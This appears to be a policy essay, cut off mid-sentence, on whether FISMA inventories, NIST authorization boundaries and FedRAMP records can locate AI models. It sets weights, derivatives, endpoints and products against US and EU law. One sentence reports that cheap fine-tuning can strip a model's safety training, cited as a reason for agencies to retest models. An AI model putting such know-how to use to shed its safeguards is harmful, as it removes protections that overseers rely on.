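# System boundaries and inventories for AI: can FISMA-style records show where models and agents are running?

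## What does FISMA require agencies to list?

US law requires every federal agency to keep an inventory of its information systems, such as databases, payroll software and e-mail networks. This requirement took its present form in 2002 and is part of FISMA, which stands for both the Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 and the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014, which updated it. Together, the two acts govern the security of agencies' computer systems. An inventory is an early step in securing those systems, because an agency can hardly protect a system it doesn't know it is running.

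Agencies now use AI models, and officials sometimes need to find everywhere a particular model is running. The FISMA inventory is an obvious place to look. Whether it helps depends on what Congress required agencies to list in it.

Under FISMA, the head of each agency is responsible for its security and may delegate that responsibility to a senior official. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), a White House office, issues guidance that agencies must follow. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes the standards, and an inspector general evaluates each agency's security every year. The statute contains no penalties, as Jaikaran, Fiorentino and colleagues explained in *Access to Agency Data and Information Technology* (2025), a guide for congressional staff. An agency that keeps a poor inventory therefore mainly risks a bad evaluation.

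### The duty, clause by clause

The inventory requirement is in 44 U.S.C. § 3505(c), in a section titled *Assignment of tasks and deadlines*. Congress put it in the part of the Code that began as the Paperwork Reduction Act, not with FISMA's other security provisions, so it appears alongside old targets for cutting federal paperwork.

The agency head must "develop and maintain" the inventory. In practice the work falls to a chief information officer, whom the agency head must appoint for such duties. The Defense Department can have several of these officers, because the Secretary of Defense and the secretary of each military department may each appoint their own.

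The inventory covers systems "operated by or under the control of" the agency. This clearly includes a system that agency staff run on agency machines, and one that a contractor runs under the agency's direction. A commercial service sold to any customer is harder to classify. Circular A-130 (OMB, 2016), the general policy on managing federal information, has a separate term, "provisioned IT service", for a service that an outside vendor owns and operates and the agency only consumes. An agency that buys access to a chatbot controls its own account and the terms of its contract, but not the vendor's machines. Section 3505 has no definition of control that would settle whether the chatbot is under the agency's control. The circular's definition of a "federal information system" is broader and includes systems that an agency only uses.

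For each system on the list, the U.S. Code also requires the agency to identify "the interfaces between each such system and all other systems or networks", expressly including those that the agency neither operates nor controls. This is the most promising clause for finding AI. If a benefits agency's case-management software sends letters to a vendor's model for summarizing, the vendor's computers may fall outside the inventory, but the agency must list the connection to them. If the vendor then passes the letters on to a model developer, the agency need not list that second connection unless the vendor's or developer's system is itself under the agency's control. The agency also need not record what is at the other end of its own connection, so an entry such as "Link to vendor X" could satisfy the clause without identifying the model.

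Agencies must update the inventory at least once a year. That interval was reasonable for payroll software, but a vendor can swap one AI model for another several times between updates. Agencies must also make the inventory available to the Comptroller General, who heads the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. Subsection (c) does not require agencies to publish it.

Then come the purposes, of which there are five. The inventory must support:

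- a wider inventory of the agency's information resources
- the planning, budgeting and buying of technology
- the monitoring and testing of security controls
- the index of major systems that the Freedom of Information Act requires agencies to give the public
- the inventories that archivists use for managing records

Security testing comes closest to the problem of finding a particular piece of software, but its unit is still the system. The last clause makes OMB responsible for guidance and oversight, which gives it much of the control over what an entry contains.

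### Two subsections (c)

Subsection (c) appears twice, with the footnote "Two subsecs. (c) have been enacted." The Homeland Security Act of November 25, 2002 added a duty to inventory information systems. Twenty-two days later, the E-Government Act, whose Title III was the original FISMA, added a duty to inventory *major* information systems. The later act's version took effect first, on the day it became law, while the Homeland Security Act's version took effect sixty days after enactment.

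Apart from punctuation and an extra "the", the two versions differ only in the word "major", which the E-Government Act's version puts before both "information systems" and "national security systems". The clauses on interfaces, updates and purposes are the same. Neither version refers to the other or repeals it. Read literally, both versions are binding, so an agency that lists only its major systems complies with the E-Government Act's version but violates the other.

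OMB reads the requirement more narrowly. Circular A-130 directs agencies to inventory their major information systems and cites section 3505(c) as the authority, without mentioning the broader version of that subsection. The circular also lets OMB and the agency decide how detailed the inventory should be.

The two acts of 2002 also left two subchapters headed "Information Security", with much the same contents. The 2014 act replaced them with one, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Coordination of Federal Information Policy* (2021), but it left both versions of subsection (c) in place. A bill that the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability reported in *Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2024* (2024) would have removed the version covering only major systems and kept the one covering all systems. It would also have required agencies to identify their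 internet-accessible systems and maintain the inventory continually, through automation and scanning, "wherever practicable". The bill did not pass, and the official text that the Government Publishing Office certified in March 2026 still has both subsections.

### What counts as a system, and as a major one

Section 3502 of the U.S. Code defines an information system as "a discrete set of information resources" organized to collect, process, maintain, use, share, disseminate or dispose of information. Information resources are information itself and related resources "such as personnel, equipment, funds, and information technology". A system in the legal sense is therefore a grouping that can include people and money, and it need not be a machine or a program. The definition contains no test for where one system ends and another begins. Agencies decide that themselves, chiefly by drawing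 an authorization boundary around everything an official accepts responsibility for when approving a system to operate.

Under Circular A-130, a system is major if it is part of an investment that needs "special management attention", or of an acquisition that meets certain Defense Department or budget definitions. OMB's examples of investments that need such attention are those that are important to an agency's mission, have high costs, or play a significant role in running its programs, finances or property. An employee who downloads a free AI model has made no investment in the budgetary sense, so the model is unlikely to become a major system under the investment test, however much work comes to depend on it.

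FISMA's security requirements apply to every information system, not just major ones. The circular also requires agencies to inventory all systems that handle personal information, and to record devices and software applications when they obtain them. But it does not bind national security systems, which include much of what the military and intelligence agencies run, though agencies may choose to apply it to them. The statute, by contrast, names national security systems in both versions of subsection (c).

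Before either version existed, a federal district court in Washington had already considered whether agencies must list all their systems or only the major ones. *Public Citizen, Inc. v. Lew* (Harris, 2000) decided a suit that the advocacy group Public Citizen had brought against OMB and six other agencies. The suit concerned an older duty, still in force, to keep a "current and complete inventory" of information resources. Public Citizen argued that a complete inventory must include every information system. OMB answered that the only systems agencies had ever had to list were the major ones.

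The judge found the text ambiguous. If a system is itself an information resource, a "complete" inventory must list every system. If it is a *set* of resources, as the statute defines it, the inventory covers systems only through a cross-reference to a directory of major ones. Because both readings were plausible, he deferred to OMB's. The Supreme Court ended that kind of deference in 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, so a judge hearing the case today would have to choose the better reading without deferring to the agency. Section 3505(c) also now has a version that omits "major", which Public Citizen could not cite in 2000.

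OMB won on the scope of the duty, but Harris found that five of the seven agencies, including OMB, had misapplied the word "major". Some had counted only systems that were costly or burdensome to maintain. The US Trade Representative's office had required that more than one unit use a system, and the Justice Department had left out all e-mail and word processing. Harris forbade all of these restrictions. He did let the trade office omit systems no longer in use, and the same rule would presumably exclude a model stored unused on a disk. Readings of "major" can differ widely. According to Public Citizen, the Justice Department's own index grew from 17 entries to 160 after a task force asked the department's components what they had.

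One of OMB's arguments was that its word processing was only an "application" on separate personal computers, not an information system. To qualify as a system, the computers would have to form an interconnected set under the same direct management control. Testimony from an OMB official indicated that they were networked, and the judge rejected the exclusion. An agency could make much the same argument today about an AI assistant on its employees' laptops.

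The State Department was another of the five. It published its list of major systems in July 2001, sixteen months before Congress passed the first subsection (c). The Department of State (2001) had no central system for preparing, tracking and delivering telegrams. It had several systems and judged that none was major on its own, but it listed them together as one major system. It also listed unclassified e-mail as one item, while acknowledging that "there is no one system, directed by one source that manages them all". Its word-processing entry describes scattered applications on a large number of servers.

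I would not call this evasion, and it was probably the sensible way to obey the court.

With grouping, the list showed telegrams as a function of the department, but not how many telegram systems there were or where any of them ran.

### The AI terms

A trained AI model is a file of numbers called weights. Software combines a user's input with those numbers, layer after layer, to produce an answer. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up about 140 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. Anyone with access to the file can copy it, and the copy works as well as the original.

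A model file does nothing until somebody loads it onto hardware. A running instance is one copy of a model, loaded on particular machines and answering requests. Operators can run thousands of instances from a single file, starting and stopping them as demand changes.

Most users reach a model through an endpoint, a network address to which their software sends requests, and don't handle files or instances themselves. One endpoint may have many instances behind it, spread over several data centers, and the operator can replace the model without changing the address.

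Some developers keep their models' weights private and sell access, as Anthropic does with its Claude models. Others publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines without telling the developer.

People who hold a model's weights can also alter them. They can fine-tune the model (train it further on new examples), compress it to fit smaller hardware, or merge it with another model. The resulting model, called a derivative, may behave much like the original but have a different name and a file that no longer matches the original's.

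An agent is a model inside software that lets it use tools and take a series of actions toward a goal. The software gives the model a task, the model replies with an action such as a search or a command, and the software carries out the action and returns the result. The model then replies with another action, and this continues until the task is done. An agent can also start another agent, which may use a different model and exist for only a few minutes.

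### Systems and models

An agency could comply with both versions of subsection (c) without recording the name of any model. Its inventory would list the case-management software and might note the connection to a vendor. The same model might also run inside forty other listed systems, in some of them under a product name, and a derivative of it might run on a laptop that isn't part of any listed system. Civilian agencies also publish a separate annual list of their AI use cases, but its entries describe purposes rather than models. When the Pentagon set out to remove Claude in 2026, it had to start from the model and find out which systems used it, through which suppliers, and on whose machines.

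## How do agencies draw a system boundary, and where does an AI model fall?

What an agency records about a system depends largely on where an official draws its authorization boundary. The system's records should describe components inside the boundary in some detail, but they usually list anything outside it only as a connection or a supplier, if at all.

Agencies set these boundaries by following NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), which Circular A-130 requires them to use. In the framework's seven steps, an agency prepares, categorizes the system by how much harm a failure would do, selects security measures (which NIST calls controls), puts them in place, assesses whether they work, authorizes the system, and monitors it for as long as it runs. Officials draw the boundary in the first step. Departments may copy the framework's tasks into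 their own manuals. The Department of Commerce's *Security and Privacy Assessment & Authorization Handbook* (2025), for example, keeps NIST's task numbers.

### Drawing the line and registering the system

The authorizing official, a senior manager who will later answer for the system's risks, is responsible for the boundary. The system owner and other officials advise. They work from design documents, network diagrams, asset lists and organization charts, and produce a written description of the boundary.

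The organization charts matter because NIST's main criterion is managerial. Components within one boundary are generally under the same "direct management", meaning the same authority over budget, program or operations. Officials also consider whether the components:

- support the same mission
- have similar security needs
- handle similar kinds of information
- operate in the same environment, or in similar ones

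NIST adds that these considerations should not limit an agency's flexibility. Two agencies with identical software could therefore draw different boundaries, and both would comply.

A boundary around too many components makes risks needlessly hard to manage, while small boundaries create more systems and raise the cost of securing them. An agency that adds an AI feature to existing software therefore has a financial reason to include it in a system it has already authorized.

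The boundary excludes separately authorized systems, even if they connect to the system inside it. It also excludes "enabling systems", which provide services such as checking passwords or monitoring the network. Someone else should be managing the risks of these excluded systems within their own boundaries, but the agency must still consider the risk of connecting to them.

The system owner then registers the system with the agency's management office, which adds it to the agency-wide inventory. NIST doesn't limit this task to major systems, so the inventory can be longer than the one Circular A-130 requires. The owner also writes a description of the system. NIST says the description "can include" suppliers, version numbers, software components and the identifiers of connected systems, among other things. A model's name would fit easily under software components, but the agency decides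 how much detail to include.

### What the official signs for

Before signing, the authorizing official receives a package containing the system's security and privacy plans, the assessors' reports, and a schedule for fixing known weaknesses. The official must decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable to the agency, individuals, other organizations and the country. Contractors can carry out every other step of the framework, but a federal official must make this decision and cannot delegate it. If the official finds the risk unacceptable, the system may not run, and the agency must halt it if it is already running.

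An approval, called an authorization to operate, includes conditions and normally an end date. For a cloud service that another organization has already authorized, the official can sign a shorter authorization to use, which states that the risk is accepted and lists any events or dates that should trigger a review. It needs no end date. The agency relies on the provider to report significant changes that may affect security or privacy.

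That reliance is a weak point for AI. A provider could replace the model behind an endpoint, keep the same data centers, encryption and access rules, and conclude in good faith that it had nothing to report, even if the new model handled the agency's letters quite differently.

Under NIST's framework, the agency and its authorizing official remain responsible for the risks of outside products and services, even when the agency buys a commodity service and has little control over the seller. An official may therefore be answerable for a model they have never heard of. NIST also warns that a service may be an acceptable risk in one system but not when it is used across a whole organization or nation. Agencies therefore have good reason to know everywhere a model is running, but an official who reviews one authorization package at a time will have trouble seeing how widely it is used.

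### The controls that create records

The records themselves come mostly from a catalog of controls, NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020). Five of its controls bear on where a model might appear:

- **PM-5, system inventory.** The agency keeps a list of its systems.
- **CM-8, component inventory.** For each system, the agency lists the hardware, software and firmware inside the boundary, in as much detail as it considers necessary for tracking.
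- **CA-3, information exchange.** The agency approves exchanges with other systems through agreements that describe the interface, the security requirements and each side's responsibilities.
- **CA-9, internal connections.** The agency authorizes connections among the components of its own system, such as laptops, printers and servers.
- **SA-9, external services.** The agency requires outside providers to meet its security requirements, defines who oversees them, and monitors whether they comply.

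A minor update in August 2025 left all five unchanged. None specifically requires the name of an AI model. CM-8 comes closest, since a model on an agency's server could count as software. CA-9 is looser because NIST allows an agency to authorize a class of similar components instead of approving each connection.

Another control, CM-2, requires a "baseline configuration", an agreed description of how the agency has set up the system. Staff must review and update it when they install or upgrade components. CM-3 lets the agency decide which types of change need formal approval, and the agency could include or leave out a change of model.

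A system's plans contain much of this information. In June 2026, NIST published the final version of *Developing Security, Privacy, and Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management Plans for Systems*, by Licata, McWhite and colleagues (2026), which replaced its 2006 guide to writing these plans. NIST's announcement, *Security, Privacy, and C-SCRM Risk Management Plans*, describes three kinds of plan, covering security, privacy and the supply chain. The new guide drops categories such as "major application" and encourages agencies to store plans as machine-readable data.

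NIST's June 2025 draft recommended giving each system a unique identifier that stays the same throughout the system's life, and it described supply-chain plans as containing inventories of suppliers, components or both. An official could search hundreds of such plans for one model in a single query, but would find only the systems whose staff had entered the model's name.

### FedRAMP's rules for cloud services

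Agencies reach many commercial models through cloud services, so some of the relevant records belong to the cloud provider. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) sets security requirements for these services and certifies them, so that agencies don't have to start their own assessments from scratch. An agency official still has to decide whether to authorize a certified service for a particular purpose.

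FedRAMP used to speak of an "authorization boundary" around the cloud service. FedRAMP's *RFC-0005 Minimum Assessment Scope Standard* (2025), an April proposal, argued that the term caused confusion because an agency's own boundary will always include resources that the provider's does not. It also associated the term with older systems that had a physical or logical perimeter. FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2025), a new standard, began to replace the boundary guidance on May 30, 2025.

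The current version is FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026). FedRAMP has two certification tracks, the newer 20x and the older Rev5. Providers seeking their first certification have had to follow the document since July 4, 2026 on 20x, and must follow it from January 1, 2027 on Rev5. Providers already certified on either track must also comply from January 1, 2027, with a grace period that ends at their first independent assessment that begins after that date.

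The rules require a provider to identify everything likely to handle federal customer data or affect its confidentiality, integrity or availability. A model that reads benefit claimants' letters clearly handles their data. If the model belongs to another company, the provider must document why it uses that company's service, how it uses and configures the service, and how it reduces the potential impact on federal data. The provider could hardly do this without identifying the service, but the rule doesn't expressly require it to state the model's version.

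Under the 2025 proposal, if a cloud product relied on another certified service, the assessment would have covered only how the product used and configured that service. An uncertified service would have received a fuller review wherever it handled or affected federal information. The 2026 scope rules apply the same documentation duty to every third-party resource in scope, certified or not.

FedRAMP excludes software that a cloud provider delivers for installation on agency systems and doesn't fully manage. Its examples include mobile apps and "agents", in the older sense of small programs that run in the background on a computer. An AI agent that an employee installs on an agency laptop would presumably be excluded too, although the cloud service it calls could still be in scope.

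### One system with three models

Suppose a benefits agency has a case-management system that uses AI in three places:

- **Path A:** it sends claimants' letters to a commercial model, through a cloud service the agency has authorized, and gets back summaries.
- **Path B:** it sorts incoming forms with an open-weight model that a technician downloaded onto the agency's own server.
- **Path C:** it extracts dates and diagnoses from medical records with a document tool whose vendor, unknown to the agency, passes the pages to a model developer.

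The table shows what an official would probably find in each record if the agency did exactly what the rules require. It also notes exceptions that depend on the agency's choices.

| Record | A: model in the cloud | B: model on the agency's server | C: model behind the vendor's tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| System inventory (PM-5) | Case-management system | Case-management system | Case-management system |
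| Component inventory (CM-8) | Software that makes the calls | Server and loading software; the model, if staff list it | The tool, if installed on agency machines |
| Exchange agreements (CA-3) | Cloud provider and connection | Nothing | Vendor and connection |
| Internal connections (CA-9) | Nothing about the model | Link to the server | Nothing about the model |
| External services (SA-9) | Cloud provider | Nothing | Vendor |
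| Baseline configuration (CM-2) | The model, if staff record the setting | The model, if staff record it | The tool and its version |
| Provider's FedRAMP documents | Probably the model, among others on offer | Nothing | Probably the model developer, if the vendor is certified |

All three models fall under the same entry in the system inventory. The agency might give the cloud service or the document tool its own entry, but that entry would probably name a product or supplier.

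On path A, the model is outside the boundary because the cloud service has its own authorization. The exchange agreement and the external-service records identify the cloud company, but that is not enough to determine which model the agency uses, since a cloud company may sell access to models from several developers. The company's FedRAMP documents may also describe every model it offers without indicating which one the agency calls.

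Software that calls a commercial model typically names the model in its request, and the agency usually has that name in a settings file. If staff treat the setting as part of the baseline configuration, an official can look up the model. But the name may be a general label that the provider points at its newest version, so the model can change while the agency's record stays the same.

The model on path B belongs inside the boundary by nearly all of NIST's criteria. It has the same managers, mission and physical environment as the rest of the case-management system, and it handles the same information. The component inventory should include the server and the software that loads the model. Staff may or may not list the model itself, depending on whether they regard its file of weights as a software component or as data.

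If they do list it, path B can produce the most precise record of the three, with the model's name, its version and the machine it runs on. That record can become less precise over time if staff fine-tune the model, save the result as "forms-sorter-2" and enter only the new name. The exchange agreements, external-service records and FedRAMP documents would not mention the model, because the agency downloaded the file without a service contract and sends no data outside. A blanket approval for all servers of that type might cover the internal connection to the server.

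If the technician never told the system owner about the download, other controls might expose it. Every federal system needs a component inventory, whether NIST's rules class it as low, moderate or high impact. According to myctrl.tools' *NIST SP 800-53 Revision 5*, an unofficial guide to the catalog, systems of moderate or high impact also need automated detection of unauthorized components and a list of permitted software. But a detection tool that looks for unfamiliar machines and programs could miss a file of weights, and a permitted program for loading models can open many different ones. The agency can at least search its own disks for weights, which it can't do on a vendor's machines.

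On path C, the agency can keep accurate records and still not know that a particular model is reading medical files. The agency lists the tool under its product name. If the tool runs on the vendor's computers, the exchange agreement and external-service records identify the vendor. The agency is not a party to the vendor's contract with the model developer.

FedRAMP certification would help here. The model developer's service is likely to handle federal customer data, so a certified vendor has to document that it uses the service. An official who suspected that the tool contained AI could check that documentation. Finding every use of one model would require checking every vendor's documents, then working out which agencies had bought which products. If the vendor isn't certified and the agency didn't ask about the vendor's suppliers, the model may not appear in any federal record.

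The agency can ask the vendor about its models. NIST notes that a customer's control over a supplier depends on the terms of the contract, and it allows agencies to request supply-chain information before authorizing a service. A contract clause requiring the vendor to disclose its models and report any change would let the agency record path C, but the five controls do not prompt the agency to include one.

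### Is authorization worth the delay?

Critics have long complained that authorization takes too much time and paperwork. *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls the process slow, duplicative and ineffective. The brief focuses on the military, where delays can be dangerous. A former intelligence officer said fixes for known software faults "were sitting on the shelf" awaiting approval, and believed the software was the reason a group of civilians had died.

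Carroll also argued that the process often fails to deliver security. Assessors rarely understand the newest commercial software, the threats to it, the military mission and NIST's framework all at once, so they can end up checking documents instead of testing whether an attacker could get in. Reformers have been trying since about 2013 to replace one-time assessments with continuous ones, but Carroll judged that authorization was still a major obstacle in 2026.

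It is hard to establish how large an obstacle the authorization process is. Carroll searched public and internal government repositories for data on how long authorizations take and found no benchmarks for the whole process or any stage of it. Published estimates differ because they use different start and end points. The brief instead relies on government documents, testimony, news reports and practitioners' accounts, and it follows a hypothetical program manager who wants to field a swarm of AI drones. This is good evidence that people find the process frustrating and sometimes harmful, but it can't show how many weeks a given reform would save.

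The complaint about static paperwork applies especially to AI, since a provider can replace a model soon after an official signs the package. Carroll's proposals include machine-readable documents, which would make it easier to search for a model, and continuous testing by AI "red teams", which would attack a system mainly to find security flaws. The red teams might also discover an unlisted model.

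Duplication is a harder case because NIST's framework evaluates people and procedures together with technology, so using the same software for a different mission currently requires another authorization. Carroll wants the military to presume that a system is adequate once one official has authorized it, provided it belongs to a defined class and meets published critical controls. The proposal would exclude nuclear command systems and certain other sensitive platforms.

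This would probably speed up authorization, but it would also remove an occasion when someone has to record that the software is running in a new place. A single authorization covering a whole military service might leave one record of where an AI product is running, instead of the ten left by ten separate authorizations. The military could avoid this loss by requiring each new user to register the system even when no new approval is needed, which would take far less work than a full assessment.

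The Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon, had recommended skipping all compliance work before authorization. Carroll rejected this because a financial penalty can't repair the damage when an unassessed system exposes sensitive data.

AI is another reason to keep some form of approval. Before an agency starts using a document tool, the authorizing official can refuse to sign until the vendor discloses which model the tool calls. Once thousands of caseworkers depend on the tool, withholding or withdrawing approval becomes much harder.

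## Can a boundary be drawn around a model itself?

An agency that wants to find every use of a model might give the model its own entry in the inventory. For that entry to work like the one for a payroll system, the model would need an identity that stays the same across updates, an owner who controls it, a finite list of parts, and known connections to other systems. Whether it has these depends on whether "the model" means the file of weights, the family of models made from that file, the endpoint where software reaches it, one running instance, or the product built on it.

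Official definitions don't settle whether a boundary can be drawn around a model. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker et al., 2026) reviewed academic papers, laws and technical standards, and collected 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms but only 43 of AI models. Many of those 43 described a model only by its relation to a system. Most official definitions derive from those of the OECD, an intergovernmental organization. Between 2019 and 2024, the OECD changed what it meant by a model from a representation of the outside world to the component that turns inputs into outputs.

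### The weights file

A standard function can compute an exact fingerprint, a short string of characters, from the contents of a file of model weights. Two files with the same fingerprint are almost certainly identical, so an agency could fingerprint a model and search its disks for matches.

The match fails if anyone changes the file. Altering one of 70 billion weights produces an unrelated string, with no sign that the two models are nearly the same. Converting the file to another format can have the same effect, even if every weight keeps its value. Statistical tests can sometimes recognize an altered model, but they give a degree of confidence instead of an exact match.

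A model can also change while its main file keeps the same fingerprint. Some fine-tuning methods leave the original weights unchanged and save the newly trained weights in a small extra file, called an adapter, which the software loads alongside the original. Sun and colleagues count the adapter as part of the model because it contains trained weights and has no use on its own. An agency that fingerprints only the main file would record the modified model as the original.

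Sun and colleagues define a model by a short list of parts: its weights (the numbers set by training) and its architecture (the exact sequence of calculations that uses them). Their definition leaves out standing instructions to the model, databases it consults, and settings such as how random its answers are. But they also put the training data within the model's scope, because it shaped the weights. Few agencies could list that data for a model they had downloaded.

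Control is a bigger problem because one set of weights can run under thousands of owners at once, each with full control of their own copy and none of the others. The developer of an open-weight model can't switch off those copies or stop people from changing them. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) points out that downstream developers can typically make larger changes to open models than to closed ones because they have the weights.

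A stored model file has no connections until someone loads it, and two identical copies can end up with entirely different connections.

### A family of derivatives

Grouping a model with everything made from it would solve the problem of small changes. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the model repository Hugging Face, defines a derived model as one that takes another model's weights and then undergoes further training, merging or quantization, a kind of compression that stores each weight less precisely. A model that shares only another's architecture or code doesn't meet this definition.

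This gives a clear rule, but applying it requires knowing a model's history. The study's annotators looked for that history in each model's documentation, its repository or an accompanying paper. If an uploader didn't name the original model, the annotators could easily miss the connection. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes how attribution becomes less complete each time someone downloads a derivative, modifies it and uploads it again.

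A family also has no fixed list of members, and no one controls all of it. A merged model belongs to two families. Public repositories hold millions of models, many derived from a fairly small number of originals, and anyone can add another without telling the original developer.

An agency can at least keep a history of the models it modifies itself. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) recommends that anyone who fine-tunes a model preserve the record of its origins, add their changes, and test its safety again. Retesting matters because models in the same family can behave very differently. According to the MAIAM paper, a few hundred training examples and a few hundred dollars of computing can remove a model's safety training. An official could therefore use a model's family to decide which models to check, but couldn't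 assume that the original's test results applied to the others.

### Is a distilled model a copy?

Distillation makes the boundary harder to draw. A developer sends many prompts to a teacher model, records its answers, and trains a student model to produce similar ones. The student may behave much like the teacher but need not contain any of its weights.

Under the inheritance rule in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, such a student isn't a derivative. A student that starts from the teacher's own weights would be, but because of those weights rather than the distillation. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) similarly classes a distilled model as a new, independent artifact and a compressed one as a version of the original.

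EU guidance draws the boundary less neatly. When developers add up the computing used to train a model, the European Commission (2025) tells them to include the training of any models they merged into it. They may leave out the training of a teacher model used for distillation, but they must count the computing that generated the teacher's answers if those answers aren't publicly accessible. The Commission also lists distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends, and it treats later development by the same provider as part of the same model's lifecycle. A company that distilled its own large model into a small one might therefore have one model under this guidance, even though the two files share no weights.

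An inventory would be wrong to call an ordinary student a copy of its teacher, because a search for the teacher's file or its modified versions should not find the student. But the relationship can still matter. If officials are worried about a fault in the teacher's answers, they would also want to know where the student is running, because it may have learned the same fault. If they instead want to remove a supplier's software, a student that another company trained and runs may be outside their order.

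### Endpoints and running instances

An endpoint's connections are easier to trace. The operator can log which accounts send requests to it, and an agency can usually find the address in its own software settings. But the operator can put new weights behind the same model name, so the name can later refer to a different model. Some providers offer dated names and promise not to change the weights behind them, which helps, but customers have to trust them to keep that promise.

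The customer also can't see the list of parts. An operator may send easy requests to a small model and hard ones to a large model, all through one address. The same model may also have several addresses if its developer licenses it to several cloud companies, so an agency couldn't block the model by blocking just one of them.

A running instance is much more definite. At any moment it has particular weights in memory on particular machines, an operator and a set of network connections. It comes closest to what people usually mean when they ask where a model is running.

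A model instance may last only minutes, but agencies need to update their inventories only once a year, so a list of instances would be out of date before anyone read it. On a shared cloud service, a single instance may also answer requests from many customers in turn, so it can't be listed under any one of them. The cloud company could keep a continuous log of instances, but an agency usually couldn't.

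### The product

Products fit existing inventories best of the five candidates, because agencies already know how to list them. A product has a name, a seller, a contract and usually a version number, and its connections appear in the exchange agreements that NIST's controls require.

Recording AI by product is the approach most likely to hide the model, because one product can contain several models and one model can be in hundreds of products. Products also change often, so an entry with the right product name can still list outdated models and uses. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from a Brussels think tank, notes that operators may modify AI systems or apply them to new purposes, and that a new use can bring new legal duties.

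Vendors have blurred the difference between a model and a product. Sun and colleagues traced the titles of the safety documents that companies publish with their models. OpenAI published a "Model Card" for GPT-3 but used "System Card" from GPT-4 on, and Anthropic made the same change with Claude 3.7. Google kept "Model Card" for Gemini 3 Pro, although the document also covers the product's safety filtering. An inventory entry for "Gemini 3 Pro" could therefore refer to the weights alone or to the weights with filters and instructions around them.

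Sun and colleagues endorsed a proposal that providers state in their documentation exactly what they consider part of the model. This would make each provider's entries clearer but not comparable with other providers' entries, since two providers could define the model differently.

### The case that a model is only a component

If no version of the model has everything a boundary needs, perhaps a model was never the right kind of thing to have one. Sun and colleagues argue that a model can "never be a system by itself". Their argument runs roughly as follows:

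1. An AI system takes inputs from an environment, physical or virtual, and produces outputs that influence one.
2. A model consists of trained numbers and the architecture for using them.
3. Numbers and an architecture can't exchange anything with an environment until someone adds an interface.
4. Therefore, a model without an interface is not an AI system.

Sun and colleagues cite Sharkey and colleagues (2024) for the opposing view that a model can be a system by itself, with no other parts, but reply that a model in isolation doesn't interact with anything. When a model appears to act alone, software is still passing text in and out, and that software is an additional part.

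The reply works if one accepts the first premise, but US law doesn't include it. The statutory definition of an information system covers resources organized to maintain information and doesn't mention an environment. Suppose an agency keeps a model's weights in a locked file store and never runs them. There is no AI system under Sun and colleagues' definition, because no interface connects the model to anything, but the file store could still be an information system under US law, since it maintains information.

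Another objection is that some problems stay in a model's weights regardless of the system built around them. Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023, partly over the personal data OpenAI had used to train its model. OpenAI added disclosures and the service returned, but Sun and colleagues note that the data may already have been embedded in the model. A remedy aimed at the system might not have addressed that. A defender of the component view can answer that regulators can impose duties on components, as they do with car brakes, without treating each component as a system.

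That answer seems right, and it limits what the argument proves. An agency can still list a model even if the model is only a component. The Defense Department's *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) does something similar. It states that "AI models do not need an ATO" (authorization to operate), but that the infrastructure underneath them does. Staff must still assess the model's security and add the evidence to the authorization package, which the guide says should include where the model came from, how its developer trained it, and the results of scans and tests. If staff do all this, an official should be able to find the model in the package even though it has no authorization of its own.

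### The case for weights plus a server

The opposing argument starts from a bigger object. Someone who runs a model needs a server, software to load the weights, and access controls to decide who may use them. Together, these could form a system:

1. In US law, an information system is a discrete set of information resources organized to process or maintain information, among other purposes.
2. Weights are information, the server and its software are information technology, and the staff who run them are personnel. All of these are information resources.
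3. An operator who puts them under one management to answer requests has organized them to process information.
4. Therefore, the weights and the things around them can form an information system, and an official can authorize it.

The system passes most of the tests that the file alone failed. It has an owner, a parts list and a set of connections, and it lasts as long as the agency keeps running it. DoD's guide also describes an AI system as an infrastructure layer together with an AI model.

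A critic could object that this boundary is drawn around the server rather than the model. If the agency replaces one model with another, the machines, managers, access rules and inventory entry all stay the same. DoD guidance supports this objection. Under that guidance, adding a model to an approved system typically will not require a new authorization, although the authorizing official makes the final decision and a change in risk should lead to a new authorization.

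A defender could reply that a system generally remains the same system when its parts are replaced. When an agency upgrades its payroll software, it records the new version in the system's baseline configuration, and it could do the same with a model. This is a good reply for an official who is responsible for the server, but it identifies the entry by its machines, so the model has no identity of its own.

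Two offices that run the same weights on separate servers would have two systems, and their inventory entries need not show that they share a model. Two entries are correct for assigning responsibility, because two managers each have a system to secure. But someone must also record that the systems share a model if the inventory is to be used to find where that model is running.

An agency also cannot draw a useful boundary around a model that runs on a vendor's server, because the agency controls only its account. The vendor can draw one around the weights and machines, and a FedRAMP assessment may examine them.

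The two arguments conflict less than they seem to. Sun and colleagues would agree that weights, a server and an interface together form a system, and proponents of the server argument can agree that the weights are one of its components. Neither argument establishes a boundary that stays with the model when someone copies it to another server.

### The EU's line between models and systems

EU law makes this distinction. The EU AI Act's *Recital 97*, part of its explanatory preamble, separates general-purpose AI models from AI systems for legal certainty. Under the recital, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. Providers of general-purpose models must, among other things, document them and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of high-risk systems, such as some hiring software, have separate duties. A company that puts its own model into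 its own product can have both sets of duties.

The Act therefore needs a way to decide when a modified model has a new provider. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) provide one. Someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (roughly, its potential for large-scale harm). A rough indicator is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that trained the original.

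The guidelines measure computing in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. For many language models, they approximate the total as

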